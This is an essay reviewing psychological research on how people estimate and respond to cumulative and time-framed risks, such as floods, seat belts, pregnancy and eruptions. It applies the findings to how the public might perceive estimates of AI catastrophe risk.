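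When the risk changes from year to year, someone who averages the yearly risks can judge a longer period safer than a shorter one. If the risk is 10% in the first year and 2% in the second, the correct total is 11.8%, but averaging gives 6%, which is less than the risk in the first year alone. If people do this with AI, a few low-risk years at the start of a forecast could lower their estimate of the total, even though extra years can't lower the actual total.

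Multiplying a yearly risk by the number of years correctly gives the average number of events, but this is higher than the chance of at least one event whenever an event can happen more than once. For example, throwing six dice produces one six on average, since six times one sixth is one. The chance of at least one six is only 67%, because some throws produce two or three sixes and others produce none.

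People may also use different methods in different situations. Beyth-Marom reached this conclusion in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* after varying whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every experiment.

McCloy and colleagues attribute several of the errors to a failure to keep track of who is still at risk. In one of their problems, each portion of an invented fruit gives 20% of the people who eat it stomach pains. If 1,000 people each eat one portion, 200 fall ill and 800 do not. A second portion makes 20% of those 800, or 160 people, ill for the first time and leaves 640. A third adds 128 and leaves 512, so 488 people have been ill at least once.

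A person who forgets to work out 20% of the new, smaller group subtracts 200 each time and ends with 400 healthy people instead of 512. A person who forgets to carry the smaller group forward subtracts 200 from the original 1,000 every time and always gets 800. McCloy and colleagues wrote a computer program that produces the right answer when it follows every step and one of these two wrong answers when it skips a step.

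### Two experiments on picturing the people still at risk

If this account is right, drawing attention to the people who are still unharmed should help others estimate the total risk. In McCloy and colleagues' first experiment, 37 people, mostly undergraduates in Dublin, solved three problems, one each about pregnancy, the fruit and an eye infection. Everyone worked through three periods one at a time, without a calculator. About half answered questions about the people who had so far escaped harm, and the rest answered questions about the original 1,000.

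Participants who answered about the people still unharmed got an average of 22.0 out of 24 estimates right, compared with 15.4 for the others. On the final question, how many people would suffer harm at least once, they averaged 2.1 correct answers across the three problems, compared with 1.1. They did better because more of them used the correct method. In their rough work, 17 of 19 used it on at least two problems, compared with 7 of 18 in the other group.

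The remaining errors followed the pattern McCloy and colleagues had expected. On 19% of the problems, participants subtracted the same number of people each year, which in the eye infection problem gives 900 infected people out of 1,000 instead of 657. On 14%, they assumed that the number who had escaped stayed the same after the first year, which gives 300 infected people.

In the second experiment, 58 students received only the fruit problem and were asked at each step how many people would fall ill for the first time. Of the 31 students whose questions pointed to the people still healthy, 18 gave the correct total, compared with 7 of the other 27.

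McCloy and colleagues also tested whether people do better with frequencies, such as "30 out of every 100 people", than with percentages. In the first experiment, the wording made no reliable difference. People who read frequencies got 18.3 of the 24 estimates right, and people who read percentages got 19.3. This result doesn't support the view, held by some psychologists, that the mind handles counts of real cases much better than probabilities. Those psychologists also hold that a probability for a unique event, such as a third world war, has no meaning, which would make the probability of an AI catastrophe meaningless too.

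This is fairly weak evidence that the two formats are equal. Each combination of wording and question had only nine or ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either format. Everyone also had to answer in the form "___ out of ___", so even the people who read percentages worked with counts. The benefit of thinking about the people still unharmed is much better supported, since it was large and appeared in both experiments.

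A reader can adapt the method to a worldwide event by imagining 1,000 equally likely futures with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe occurs in ten of them in the first year and in 1% of the remaining 990 in the second. After ten years, about 904 are left. McCloy and colleagues did not test this kind of problem, and people may find it harder to imagine 1,000 futures than 1,000 villagers.

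### Motivation

Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005) argue in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk* that people may underestimate a total risk because they want it to be low, as well as through the reasoning mistakes described above. In an experiment, participants underestimated the cumulative risk of catching a sexually transmitted disease from appealing prospective partners, and based their judgments on irrelevant information. In a second study, people more committed to their current partner gave lower estimates of their cumulative risk, partly because they saw the partner as less risky.

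The second study was correlational, so it can't establish that commitment lowered the estimates. People with safer partners may be more willing to commit to them. The experiment is stronger evidence because a partner's appeal doesn't indicate whether they are infected.

Motivation could also affect estimates of AI risk. Someone who has spent years building a system, or owns shares in the company, has a reason to prefer a low total, and other people may have reasons to prefer a high one. Knäuper and colleagues' results can only suggest this possibility, because partners and AI companies differ in many ways.

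### Whether people underestimate cumulative risk

Most of Fuller and colleagues' patients, and many of Doyle's participants, multiplied the risk of one exposure by the number of exposures, which gives too high a total. Yet researchers often summarize this literature by saying that people underestimate cumulative risk. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) do so in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, citing Doyle and Fuller and colleagues among others.

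*Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (De La Maza, Davis and colleagues, 2019) helps explain the conflict. When people were asked about the chance of at least one flood over an extended period, their answers formed two clusters, with one group severely underestimating the risk and the other moderately overestimating it.

An average can hide a split between people who multiply the yearly risk by the number of years and people who leave it unchanged. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% and the correct total over 30 years is 26%. If 60 people out of 100 multiply and answer 30%, and the other 40 answer 1%, the average answer is about 18%. That average would suggest that people underestimate cumulative risk, even though most of them overestimated it.

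The two mistakes also differ in size, which fits the two-group pattern. Multiplying the yearly figure overshoots only moderately when the total is small, whereas leaving it unchanged can make the estimate many times too low. The average estimate for rare events will therefore tend to be too low unless nearly everyone multiplies. Overshooting matters more for frequent events over long periods. For example, a risk of 1% a month, the cap that the AI Futures Project proposed for each company, comes to 45% over five years if it stays constant, but multiplication gives 60%.

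De La Maza and colleagues also linked the estimates to decisions. Their online survey included choices about flood insurance. According to a conference summary by De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, participants judged the risk and made their choices in random order. People who underestimated the total made more risk-seeking choices (they were more willing to risk a loss) than people who overestimated it.

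That link alone does not show that low estimates caused the riskier choices, since careless people might both skip the calculation and go without insurance. But De La Maza and colleagues also found that people judged the risk more accurately and made better choices when they saw cumulative figures for the relevant periods instead of yearly probabilities. For the group that had overestimated the total, a more accurate estimate would be lower, so giving people the total would not simply make everyone more afraid.

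*Testing implicit assumptions and explicit recommendations* (2010) describes two studies in which people received the probability of catching chlamydia or HIV, either from a single incident or cumulatively over repeated incidents. Both kinds of figure could make people feel less vulnerable to chlamydia and less inclined to reduce their risk, but neither had any effect for HIV.

People may have initially assumed a higher risk than the figures they were given. This seems plausible given the pregnancy research Ela (2017) summarizes. Young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once and to underestimate the chance from doing so repeatedly. Telling them only the true risk from a single occasion would correct the first error but could worsen the second.

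How people react to an explicit total for AI risk will likewise depend on what they already believe. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years would probably alarm someone who had been thinking of 1% a year and never added it up, but it might reassure someone who had expected catastrophe within the decade.

### Skill with numbers

McCloy and colleagues' experiments separate two skills that these problems require: choosing the right calculation and doing it correctly. In the second experiment, 38 of the 58 students chose the right method, but 13 of them then made an arithmetical mistake. A calculator would have helped those 13, but not the 16 students who added the same number of sick people each time or assumed that the number never changed.

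Neither McCloy and colleagues nor Fuller and colleagues measured their participants' general numeracy, so their results can't show how much better a highly numerate person would do. Their participants were mainly students and elderly patients. AI researchers and professional forecasters use probabilities far more often, and many of them would know the formula or look it up, so the share of wrong answers in these experiments isn't a reliable estimate of how many experts would get it wrong.

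People who know the formula can still make mistakes. McCloy and colleagues made one in an example about a risk that can strike only once. They imagine three rounds of Russian roulette with bullets in two of the revolver's six chambers, so each shot has a one-in-three chance of killing the player. They count 15 ways the game can go, seven of which end in death, and conclude that the chance of death is 7/15, or 47%.

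The 15 ways are not equally likely. Death on the first shot has a probability of 1/3, while each full sequence of three shots has a probability of only 1/27. If the player spins the cylinder before every shot, the chance of death is 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 = 19/27, or about 70%. The chance of at least one harm would be the same if the harm could be repeated, because later shots can't change whether a first harm occurred. The ordinary compounding formula therefore also applies to extinction, which can happen only once.

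Participants in these experiments received the same risk for every period. McCloy and colleagues deliberately kept to this simple case, and they note that people struggle even with it. A forecast in which AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable is harder, because the risk changes from year to year.

### From a total back to a yearly risk

News reports about AI usually give a probability for a decade or longer, and readers have to judge how much danger it implies for a year. People in the experiments on contraception, disasters, strokes and floods all did the opposite, estimating the risk over a long period from the risk over a short one. Fischhoff did have some people work backwards from a target probability by coloring black sectors on three blank spinners, but the target was the chance that all three would land on black, not that at least one would.

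People who ignore the period when estimating a total from a yearly risk get a total that is too low. If they ignore it when estimating a yearly risk from a total, the yearly risk will be too high. For example, someone who reads 10% within a decade as 10% a year is assuming a 65% risk over the decade. Dividing the 10% by ten would give nearly the right yearly risk, if the risk is constant.

Chaudhry and colleagues give an example of how ignoring the period can mislead a reader. A 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years corresponds to 1% a year, while a 26% chance over 200 years corresponds to 0.15%. The first annual risk is almost seven times the second, but a reader who notices only the 26% will think the risks are equal.

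## How a longer period changes concern and protective choices

People who struggle to calculate how a repeated risk accumulates can be given the total. For example, a homeowner can be told that the chance of a flood is 26% over 30 years, instead of 1% a year. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether the larger number leads people to protect themselves more. In experiments on flood insurance, it usually has. Drivers who learned their lifetime risk of injury said they would wear seat belts more often, but there is little evidence that they did.

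### Why people ignore small risks

One proposed explanation is a *threshold of concern*, a probability below which a person ignores a danger. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), explain that such a threshold would make sense because nobody has the time or energy to guard against every hazard. Someone who worried about falling elevators and bursting dams would get little else done. Dangers with a probability near zero are the obvious ones to ignore.

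Their evidence includes a game in which players managed a farm and decided whether to insure it against five natural hazards. The rarer hazards did more damage, so all five had the same average loss of $495. Every policy cost $500.

| Chance of the hazard | Loss if it happened | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
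| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Only a third of the players insured against the rarest hazard, although they would have lost the farm if it had struck. Traditional economic theories of insurance had assumed the opposite, that people would most want protection from rare losses they could not bear.

The share of players who insured hardly changed between 1% and 10%, so the results do not show a sharp threshold that everybody shares. Another possible explanation for the results is that people tend to see insurance as an investment, as Slovic and his coauthors found, and a policy against a frequent loss is more likely to pay something back.

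The other proposed cause of inaction is *narrow bracketing*, which means judging a repeated risk one period at a time. *Broad bracketing* means judging many periods together. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, a homeowner dismisses a 1% yearly flood risk without considering that the risk over ten years in the house is about 10%. Someone who thinks only about today considers a risk of about 0.003%.

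Either cause can operate without the other. Someone with a high threshold might think about all ten years and still find 10% too small to bother with, while someone who brackets narrowly might take a 10% risk seriously but never notice that they face one. Giving the probability for a longer period could help both, because the first would see a bigger number and the second would be prompted to think about the years ahead.

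### Seat belts: one trip or 40,000

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic and colleagues estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in an injury that disabled somebody beyond the day of the accident. A driver who left the belt off therefore avoided a small discomfort and was almost never hurt, which reinforced the habit.

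The risk of driving looks much larger over a lifetime than over a single trip. At 800 trips a year, an American would make 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving. If accidents happen at random, the chance of dying in one over those 50 years is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

To find out whether the lifetime figures would change people's minds, Slovic and his coauthors recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned 41 to read the chances of death and injury on a single trip and 38 to read the chances over 40,000 trips. Beforehand, the groups had not differed in how often they wore seat belts or how effective they thought seat belts were.

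Of those who read the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of those who read the lifetime figures expected to wear belts more often. In the lifetime group, 78% supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 54% in the single-trip group.

However, each group also read an argument that matched its figures. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary" and that the effort of wearing one was unlikely to be worthwhile. The lifetime group read that wearing belts was "quite important" and that the effort was likely to be worthwhile. These arguments could have produced a difference even if both groups had received the same figures.

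The last part of the experiment has the same problem. Everybody saw both sets of figures with their arguments, and 80% said the lifetime version was more convincing. Because they judged the figures and arguments together, the result doesn't show how much the 40,000 trips contributed.

The participants were also predicting their own behavior minutes after reading advice about it. Slovic and his coauthors had "no assurance" that the new attitudes would last or affect what people did in their cars, where every safe trip without a seat belt would continue to reinforce not wearing one.

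### What drivers did after hearing the lifetime risk

A larger trial for the US road safety agency did look inside people's cars. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, randomly assigned 285 people aged 18 to 23 to eight groups. Four groups saw or heard a version of an announcement about lifetime risk, styled as a television or radio advertisement, in which an announcer explained that Americans make more than 45,000 car trips in a lifetime and that one in three Americans will be seriously injured.

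A fifth group received all four versions of the announcement. Its members then telephoned 16 times over the next four weeks to hear it again, for two dollars a call. Of the three comparison groups, one watched a film in which crash survivors praised seat belts, another watched a film about drunk driving, and the last received no message.

Participants came twice, a month apart. A man posing as a parking attendant noted whether they were wearing seat belts when they arrived and when they left.

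After the lifetime message, more participants reported an increase in belt use than a decrease, but the same was true of people who had watched the film about drunk driving. The difference was 28 percentage points in the group that kept telephoning, 15 points across the four groups that received a single version, and 14 points among those who had watched the film. In the group with no message, it was slightly negative.

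The parking attendant's notes do not support these reports. Belt use rose from 14% at the first arrival to 29% at the last departure, but it rose in every group, and most among people who had received no message.

| Group | First arrival | Last departure |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk, television, with a promise to buckle up | 13% | 29% |
| Lifetime risk, radio, with a promise | 18% | 19% |
| Lifetime risk, television, no promise | 18% | 23% |
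| Lifetime risk, radio, no promise | 21% | 36% |
| Lifetime risk, all versions and 16 telephone calls | 9% | 26% |
| Crash survivors | 16% | 32% |
| Drunk driving | 15% | 34% |
| No message | 6% | 30% |

With about 35 people in each group, one person accounts for roughly three percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The group with no message also had the most room to improve. Still, these results give no evidence that hearing the lifetime risk increased seat belt use.

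Schwalm and Slovic suggested two reasons for the general rise in belt use. Participants may have realized what the attendant was doing, or they may have thought about belts because the questionnaires everybody filled in asked about the risk of injury. Belt use had already reached 25% when people drove away from the first session, which fits either explanation.

The announcement failed even though 87% of those who had received a single version correctly recalled at the end that one person in three would be seriously injured. Their views on whether accidents were too unlikely to make seat belts worth the inconvenience hardly changed, and the share who moved toward disagreeing exceeded the share who moved toward agreeing by only four percentage points. Many people evidently knew the larger number without feeling that the danger had become more pressing.

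The earlier result on legislation did not reappear either. None of the messages consistently increased support for seat-belt laws, and after a month every group supported fines less than at the start. This was not an exact repetition, because the questions differed from those in the first experiment and these young participants had disliked such laws from the beginning. Still, the result suggests that the arguments, more than the figures, may have produced the 24-point gap in the original study.

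Another trial gave people brief messages about seat belts and the risk of injury, and also had them phone in to hear the messages again. It found no effect on observed belt use.

Later accounts of this research disagree. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) cites the 1982 trial for its claim that messages about lifetime risk "can increase actual seat belt use", but the observations in that trial don't support the claim. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985), a magazine article published a month after that paper, quotes Slovic calling the advertisements "one more flop". By then Slovic supported laws that made seat belts compulsory.

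### Floods and small gambles

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people given the risk of flooding over 30 years perceived more danger than people given the risk for one year. This finding is about perception, and as the seat-belt trial shows, a change in what people think or report may not change what they do.

In an experiment by Webb and Shu (2017), as described by Chaudhry and colleagues, people chose between a certain loss of $4 and a gamble played 50 times, with a 90% chance of losing 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents on each play. Those who saw the possible totals for all 50 plays were more likely to take the certain loss.

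But the gamble is a mistake for anybody on those figures. Even a player who lost only 10 cents every time would lose $5 in total, and the average loss is $7. Showing the totals may simply have helped people notice this. Whether to insure a house with a small yearly risk of flooding is a harder choice, because most owners who go without insurance for a few years will save money.

### Thirty-year figures and flood insurance

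Chaudhry and colleagues ran six online experiments in which the choice was closer to real insurance. In the first, participants had $95 and could either give up 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. The average loss was the same either way. They made this choice in 15 rounds, without knowing how many there would be. After each round, they saw whether the gamble had produced a loss. To make the choices matter, the researchers picked about one participant in a hundred and paid them according to their decisions.

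Half the participants read that the gamble had a 1% chance of a loss in one play. The other half read that the same gamble had a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. Later experiments presented the choice as a yearly decision about flood insurance. The table gives the results for the first round.

| Experiment | Chose protection after reading 1% | Increase after reading 26% over 30 periods |
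|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 58% | 12 points |
| Flood insurance | 62% | 15 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over between rounds | 56% | 13 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 72% | 6 points |

The effect was smaller among people who lived with a real flood risk. More than a third of them had been through a flood, and over half had bought flood insurance at some time. Many chose insurance whichever figure they saw, so there were fewer people left to persuade. Campaigners who already worry about AI may likewise change their behavior very little when they read a ten-year figure instead of a yearly one.

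The experiments also tested whether the effect would fade. In earlier research, people who could see outcomes for themselves came to rely on that experience and ignore the probabilities they had read. A homeowner who goes several years without a flood might do the same. In the abstract gamble, the share of people choosing protection fell by about one percentage point a round, but it fell no faster among those who had read 26% than among the others. In most of the experiments, the gap between the two groups lasted through all 15 rounds, even when a loss occurred partway through.

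The one exception was among residents of flood-prone counties who experienced a flood in the fourth round. For them, the advantage of the 30-year figure disappeared in the fifth round but returned in later rounds. People who had been insured tended to drop their insurance straight after the flood, perhaps because they thought another was unlikely so soon. The 30-year figure had persuaded more people to insure, so more people in that group could drop their insurance.

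These results are much more encouraging than those from the seat-belt trial, but the tests were also easier. Participants chose insurance on the same screen where they read about the risk, and all 15 "years" passed in one session, whereas the drivers had to remember the message for a month and act on it in their own cars. The flood experiments show that stating a risk over a longer period can change an immediate choice, but they didn't test whether it would change a habit.

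### The size of the number and the length of the period

For a fixed yearly risk, the stated probability grows with the period. Chaudhry and colleagues first varied the period and the probability together. In their fifth experiment, all 1,081 participants faced the same 1% yearly risk, but the researchers stated it over periods from one to 200 years.

| Statement of the risk | Increase in first-round insurance compared with "1% in one year" |
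|---|---|
| 5% over 5 years | 14 points |
| 10% over 10 years | 16 points |
| 26% over 30 years | 17 points |
| 87% over 200 years | 17 points |

Nearly all of the gain came from lengthening the period from one year to five. Extending it from five years to 200 multiplied the stated probability by more than 17 but had no clear further effect. This is consistent with many people having a threshold between 1% and 5%. It is also consistent with people taking very long periods less seriously, which could cancel out the effect of the higher probability.

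The sixth experiment distinguished between these possibilities. Its 2,303 participants each made a single choice after reading one of five probabilities (1%, 10%, 26%, 63% or 87%) over either 10 or 200 years. This time the underlying yearly risk differed between groups.

Larger probabilities led more people to insure, but the size of the probability had less influence when the period was long. Fewer than 40% of people insured after reading "1% over 10 years", compared with more than 55% after reading "10% over 10 years". Going from 1% to 63% raised purchases by 21 percentage points when the period was 200 years, and by about twice as much when it was 10 years. In a linear estimate, each additional percentage point of probability was associated with a 0.4-point increase in purchases over 10 years and a 0.2-point increase over 200.

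People therefore noticed the period but adjusted for it far too little. A 10% chance over 200 years implies about one-twentieth the yearly risk of a 10% chance over 10 years. For probabilities below 50%, people bought insurance at similar rates whichever period they read. The period made a clear difference only at 63%. Each group had about 230 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but a twentyfold difference in risk should have had a large effect.

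Most well-known estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are between 10% and 25%, within the range where the length of the period hardly affected choices. If readers treat AI in the same way, they will respond about as strongly to a 10% chance of extinction within two centuries as to a 10% chance within a decade. In that case, a newspaper that leaves out the period may do less harm than expected, but only because many readers would have made little use of that information.

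In the fifth experiment, purchases fell noticeably in the sixth round among people who had read a five-year figure, and in the eleventh round among people who had read a ten-year figure. Some participants apparently believed they were safe once the stated period had passed without a flood, although the risk in the next round was still 1%. Someone who remembers a forecast of catastrophe "by 2030" could likewise feel safe in 2031, whether or not the danger had fallen.

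### Whether the longer figure informs or distorts

A 30-year figure that makes people buy more insurance does not necessarily help them. If they care only about the coming year, they may overestimate that year's risk when they try to guess it from the 30-year figure, and buy insurance because of that error. But the 30-year figure may be useful in itself to people who expect to face the risk for many years.

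Chaudhry and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations in the experiment with residents of flood-prone counties. One group read both figures, 1% for one year and 26% for 30 years. If the 30-year figure affects people only because it misleads them about the coming year's risk, adding the correct yearly figure should remove the effect. If people care about the 30-year risk itself, some of the effect should remain.

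In the first round, people who saw both figures bought insurance about as often as people who saw only the 1%, and 5.5 percentage points less often than people who saw only the 26%. Neither difference was statistically reliable, so the results don't establish that seeing only the figure for the longer period misled people.

Across all 15 rounds, people who saw both figures bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the yearly figure and 2.2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. The researchers took this as a sign that the 30-year figure misleads some buyers and informs others. After they adjusted for personal characteristics such as age, attitude to risk and experience of floods, people who saw both figures no longer differed from those who saw only the 30-year figure.

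This is weak evidence. The researchers decided on the combined analysis only after seeing the first results, and they describe it as suggestive. The analysis also treats 15 choices by one person as if 15 different people had made them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The experiment doesn't show whether giving a probability for a longer period mostly informs people's judgment or mostly distorts it.

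Insurance prices are another reason for caution about using longer periods. In the first two experiments, insurance cost no more than the average loss, so buyers lost nothing on average and gained some security. In the third, some participants faced a price almost three times the average loss. Fewer of them bought insurance, but the 30-year figure still increased purchases by about 13 percentage points. Very cautious people may have good reason to pay that much, but the longer figure appears to increase purchases of overpriced insurance as much as it does for fairly priced insurance.

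Buyers also saw the flood risk over 30 years but the price of insurance for only one year. In the experiment with residents of flood-prone counties, a year's cover cost 450 units of an invented currency and a flood cost 45,000. Premiums over 30 years would total 13,500, and buyers who saw that total beside the 26% risk might have found the insurance less attractive.

Comparing a long-term risk with a short-term cost is sometimes reasonable. A year of home insurance covers only that year, but a year of AI safety research could lower the risk in every later year, as in Gan's model of an early pause. It may therefore be right to weigh the cost of that research against the risk over a much longer period.

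### How far the results carry over to AI

None of these experiments concerned AI, but the flood results suggest that a longer period would matter most for risks of about 1% per period, such as the AI Futures Project's proposed monthly cap for each company. Over a year, that cap is equivalent to about 11%, which may pass many people's threshold of concern. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is probably above that threshold already, so stating it over a longer period might not increase concern much.

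At the other extreme, some safety limits are so low that they would look small over any sensible period. The yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case is one in ten million, which adds up to only about 0.001% over a century.

In the flood experiments, the researchers also told participants the risk, which stayed the same from round to round. Estimates of AI risk, by contrast, vary enormously among experts, and the danger may rise steeply as systems improve. Chaudhry and colleagues expect people to give less weight to a stated probability when they believe it will change, which would weaken the effect of any time frame.

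Another difference is that floods recur. Someone who loses an uninsured house can buy insurance before the next flood, and neighbors can learn from the loss. Human extinction can happen only once, and until then people will have experienced only years without it. Slovic and colleagues argued that drivers learned from each safe trip to leave their seat belts off. Developers and the public could similarly learn from each uneventful release of a new AI system that precautions are a waste of effort. Smaller AI accidents might correct that impression, but they might not happen before a catastrophe.

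Insurance is also a poor model for what people can do about AI. A homeowner can buy flood insurance without anyone else's agreement, and it pays out after a flood. No policy pays out after extinction, so AI precautions have no appeal to people who think of insurance as an investment. People also can't buy private protection from a worldwide catastrophe. They can support a law, vote for a candidate or press a company to change its plans, but the outcome depends on what many others do. The larger probability given for a longer period might therefore worry people more without leading them to do more.

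The closest evidence on collective protection comes from research on seat-belt laws. Support for these laws increased in the early research, but people were also given persuasive arguments, and the later trial found no consistent change. A seat-belt law mainly makes individuals protect themselves, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would require companies and governments to give up something their rivals might keep.

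People might not ignore AI risk just because its yearly probability is small. In 1978, Slovic and his coauthors noted that many people reacted strongly to the possibility of a nuclear reactor accident. They thought critics of nuclear power saw such accidents as quite likely, partly because these critics had no direct experience of safe reactors and relied on news coverage that concentrated on breakdowns. The 1985 paper by Slovic and colleagues added that people judge a hazard not only by the expected number of deaths but also by how much dread it evokes, whether it could cause a catastrophe and whether it threatens future generations. In all these respects, an AI catastrophe is far more like a reactor accident than a car crash or a flooded basement, so the period attached to its probability may affect public concern less than it affected sales of flood insurance.

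## When a shorter or nearer period raises concern

In the flood experiments, a longer period led more people to insure because the stated probability was larger. But a shorter period can be more alarming because it makes the danger feel nearer.

### Harm "every day" and harm "every year"

Around 2001, smoking killed about 1,206 Americans a day, or 440,000 a year. Chandran and Menon (2004) argued in *When a Day Means More than a Year* that readers respond differently to these two ways of stating the same death rate. They relied on *construal level theory*, which holds that people picture near events in concrete detail and distant ones in the abstract. Someone moving house tomorrow thinks about carrying boxes, while someone moving next year thinks about starting a new life. "Every day" might likewise make a disease seem close and vivid, although "every year" also describes the present.

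In their first experiment, 46 undergraduates read about mononucleosis, an infection that spreads through kissing. One group read that "a significant number of people" caught it every day, and the other read the same statement with "every year" instead. The students then estimated their own chance of catching it on a scale from 0 to 100. The average estimate was 22 in the "every day" group and about 5 in the "every year" group.

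Most of that gap came from students rating their own risk well below the average undergraduate's after the yearly wording. They put the average undergraduate's risk at 21, four times their own. After the daily wording, they put it at 26 and their own at 22.

A second experiment, with 64 students and an article on cell phone radiation, produced averages of 68 and 26. The article recommended easy precautions to some students and difficult ones to others. Students who read the yearly wording were more willing to learn about the problem and sign up for a newsletter if the precautions were easy, but the difficulty made no difference to students who read the daily wording. Most proposed precautions against AI catastrophe are difficult, so this result would matter if it applied to them too, but willingness to sign up for a newsletter is weak evidence that someone would accept a real sacrifice.

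In the third experiment, 153 students read about heart disease. Some read about people who "succumb to" it and others about people who "avert" it. Chandran and Menon also compared "tomorrow" with "a year from now". The table shows the students' average estimates of their own lifetime risk.

| Wording | People succumb | People avert it |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 56 | 34 |
| Every year | 42 | 42 |
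| Tomorrow | 48 | 37 |
| A year from now | 37 | 45 |

The nearer wording raised estimates when people succumbed and lowered them when people escaped. The second effect was weaker, and neither of its two differences was statistically reliable by itself on this measure.

The phrase "a significant number" makes these results hard to interpret. If it means roughly the same number in both versions, "every day" implies about 365 times as many cases as "every year", so a higher estimate is sensible. Chandran and Menon's participants did infer that a larger share of people was at risk when they read the daily wording. The same inference would explain the reversal, since the daily wording would imply that more people escape, which suggests less danger.

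The comparison between "tomorrow" and "a year from now" is less open to this objection because neither phrase implies a higher frequency. Chandran and Menon mention two other studies that used matching numbers and found the same effect, but they give no details. *Thinking concretely increases the perceived likelihood of risks* (Lermer, Streicher and colleagues, 2016) provides independent support for Chandran and Menon's explanation.

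### Near harms and large numbers

These results are consistent with the research on lifetime and 30-year risks. For example, Henrich, McClure and Crozier (2015) found in *Effects of risk framing on earthquake risk perception* that lifetime figures helped people recognize the danger. A lifetime figure makes the probability look larger. Chandran and Menon's daily wording made the harm feel nearer, and their articles gave no probability that a shorter period would have made smaller.

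The two effects conflict when a statement includes both a number and a period. *How to make a risk seem riskier* contrasts "100 people die from cancer every day" with "36,500 people die from cancer every year". Construal level theory predicts that the daily figure will seem worse, while the *ratio bias*, a tendency to respond to the larger count, predicts that the yearly figure will. Neither gives a rule that holds for every statement.

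For a small probability of a single catastrophe, the size of the number probably matters more than how near the risk feels. A 1% yearly risk is about 0.003% a day, which many people would dismiss even if it felt near. Extinction also has no daily death toll to report. Daily wording suits AI harms that already recur, such as fraud and cyberattacks, better, so Chandran and Menon's results apply more directly to those harms than to p(doom).

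### When people expect the event

A forecast such as "10% within ten years" leaves readers to decide when in the ten years the event is most likely. *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) studied this with 179 scientists, emergency managers and others whose work involves such forecasts. One group read that volcanologists saw a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption "in the next 10 years". The other group read the same forecast with the、words "within the next 10 years".

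They then rated the likelihood of an eruption in particular years, from "extremely unlikely" (1) to "virtually certain" (7).

| Wording | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In" | 4.60 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 4.77 |
| "Within" | 4.71 | 4.85 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

In the "in" group, 23 people rated year 10 as more likely than year 1, six did the opposite, and 45 gave both years the same rating. In the "within" group, the numbers were 16, eight and 48, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants therefore did not rate the eruption as more likely at the end of the window, and the average shift was about half a step on a seven-step scale.

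If the eruption rate is constant, an eruption is as likely in year 10 as in year 1, provided none has happened before then. The *first* eruption is less likely to happen in year 10 than in year 1, because it will often have happened earlier. Neither interpretation justifies a higher rating for year 10, but anyone who took "year 10" to mean "by year 10" had good reason to rate it higher.

The ratings for year 1 contain a larger error in the opposite direction. A 68–88% chance over ten years is about 11–19% a year at a constant rate. The rating scale came from climate reports, where probabilities that low are called "unlikely". Yet 65% of the "within" group rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. They seem to have applied the ten-year probability to each year. People can therefore expect an event to come late and still overestimate its risk in the first year.

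Later studies found the same late shift over other periods. In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues found it in forecasts for less than a week, where the word "within" no longer prevented it. Scientists and non-scientists did not differ significantly, so expertise may offer little protection.

In *A tale of two cities*, McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015) gave earthquake forecasts to 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch. Participants judged the risk of a Wellington earthquake higher toward the end of a 50-year window. Their estimates for a large aftershock in Christchurch rose at first and then leveled off.

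Aftershocks become less frequent over time. *Do aftershock probabilities decay with time?* (Michael, 2012) discusses the standard model, in which the rate is inversely proportional to the time since the main earthquake. The expected number of aftershocks is therefore the same between days one and two as between days two and four, or days four and eight. Estimates that rise at the start of the window move in the wrong direction.

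### Whether late expectations delay action

Emma Hudson-Doyle, who led the volcano research, told the NZ Herald that people discount the risk in the nearest days and "delay getting prepared or taking actions". Such delay is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shift in expectations. McClure and colleagues found that people's stated likelihood of preparing stayed constant across the window, although their estimates of the risk changed.

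Misreading the period a probability covers can change a decision. When Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate a hypothetical town, more chose to evacuate in the less likely of two scenarios. Many participants had misunderstood how the stated probability related to its period.

Adding a nearer period to the forecast may help. In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) found that doing so reduced the late shift in a forecast that ran from 24 hours to one week, but did not remove the shift in one that ran from seven days to one year. The second result is less encouraging for AI, since most estimates of catastrophe cover a decade or more.

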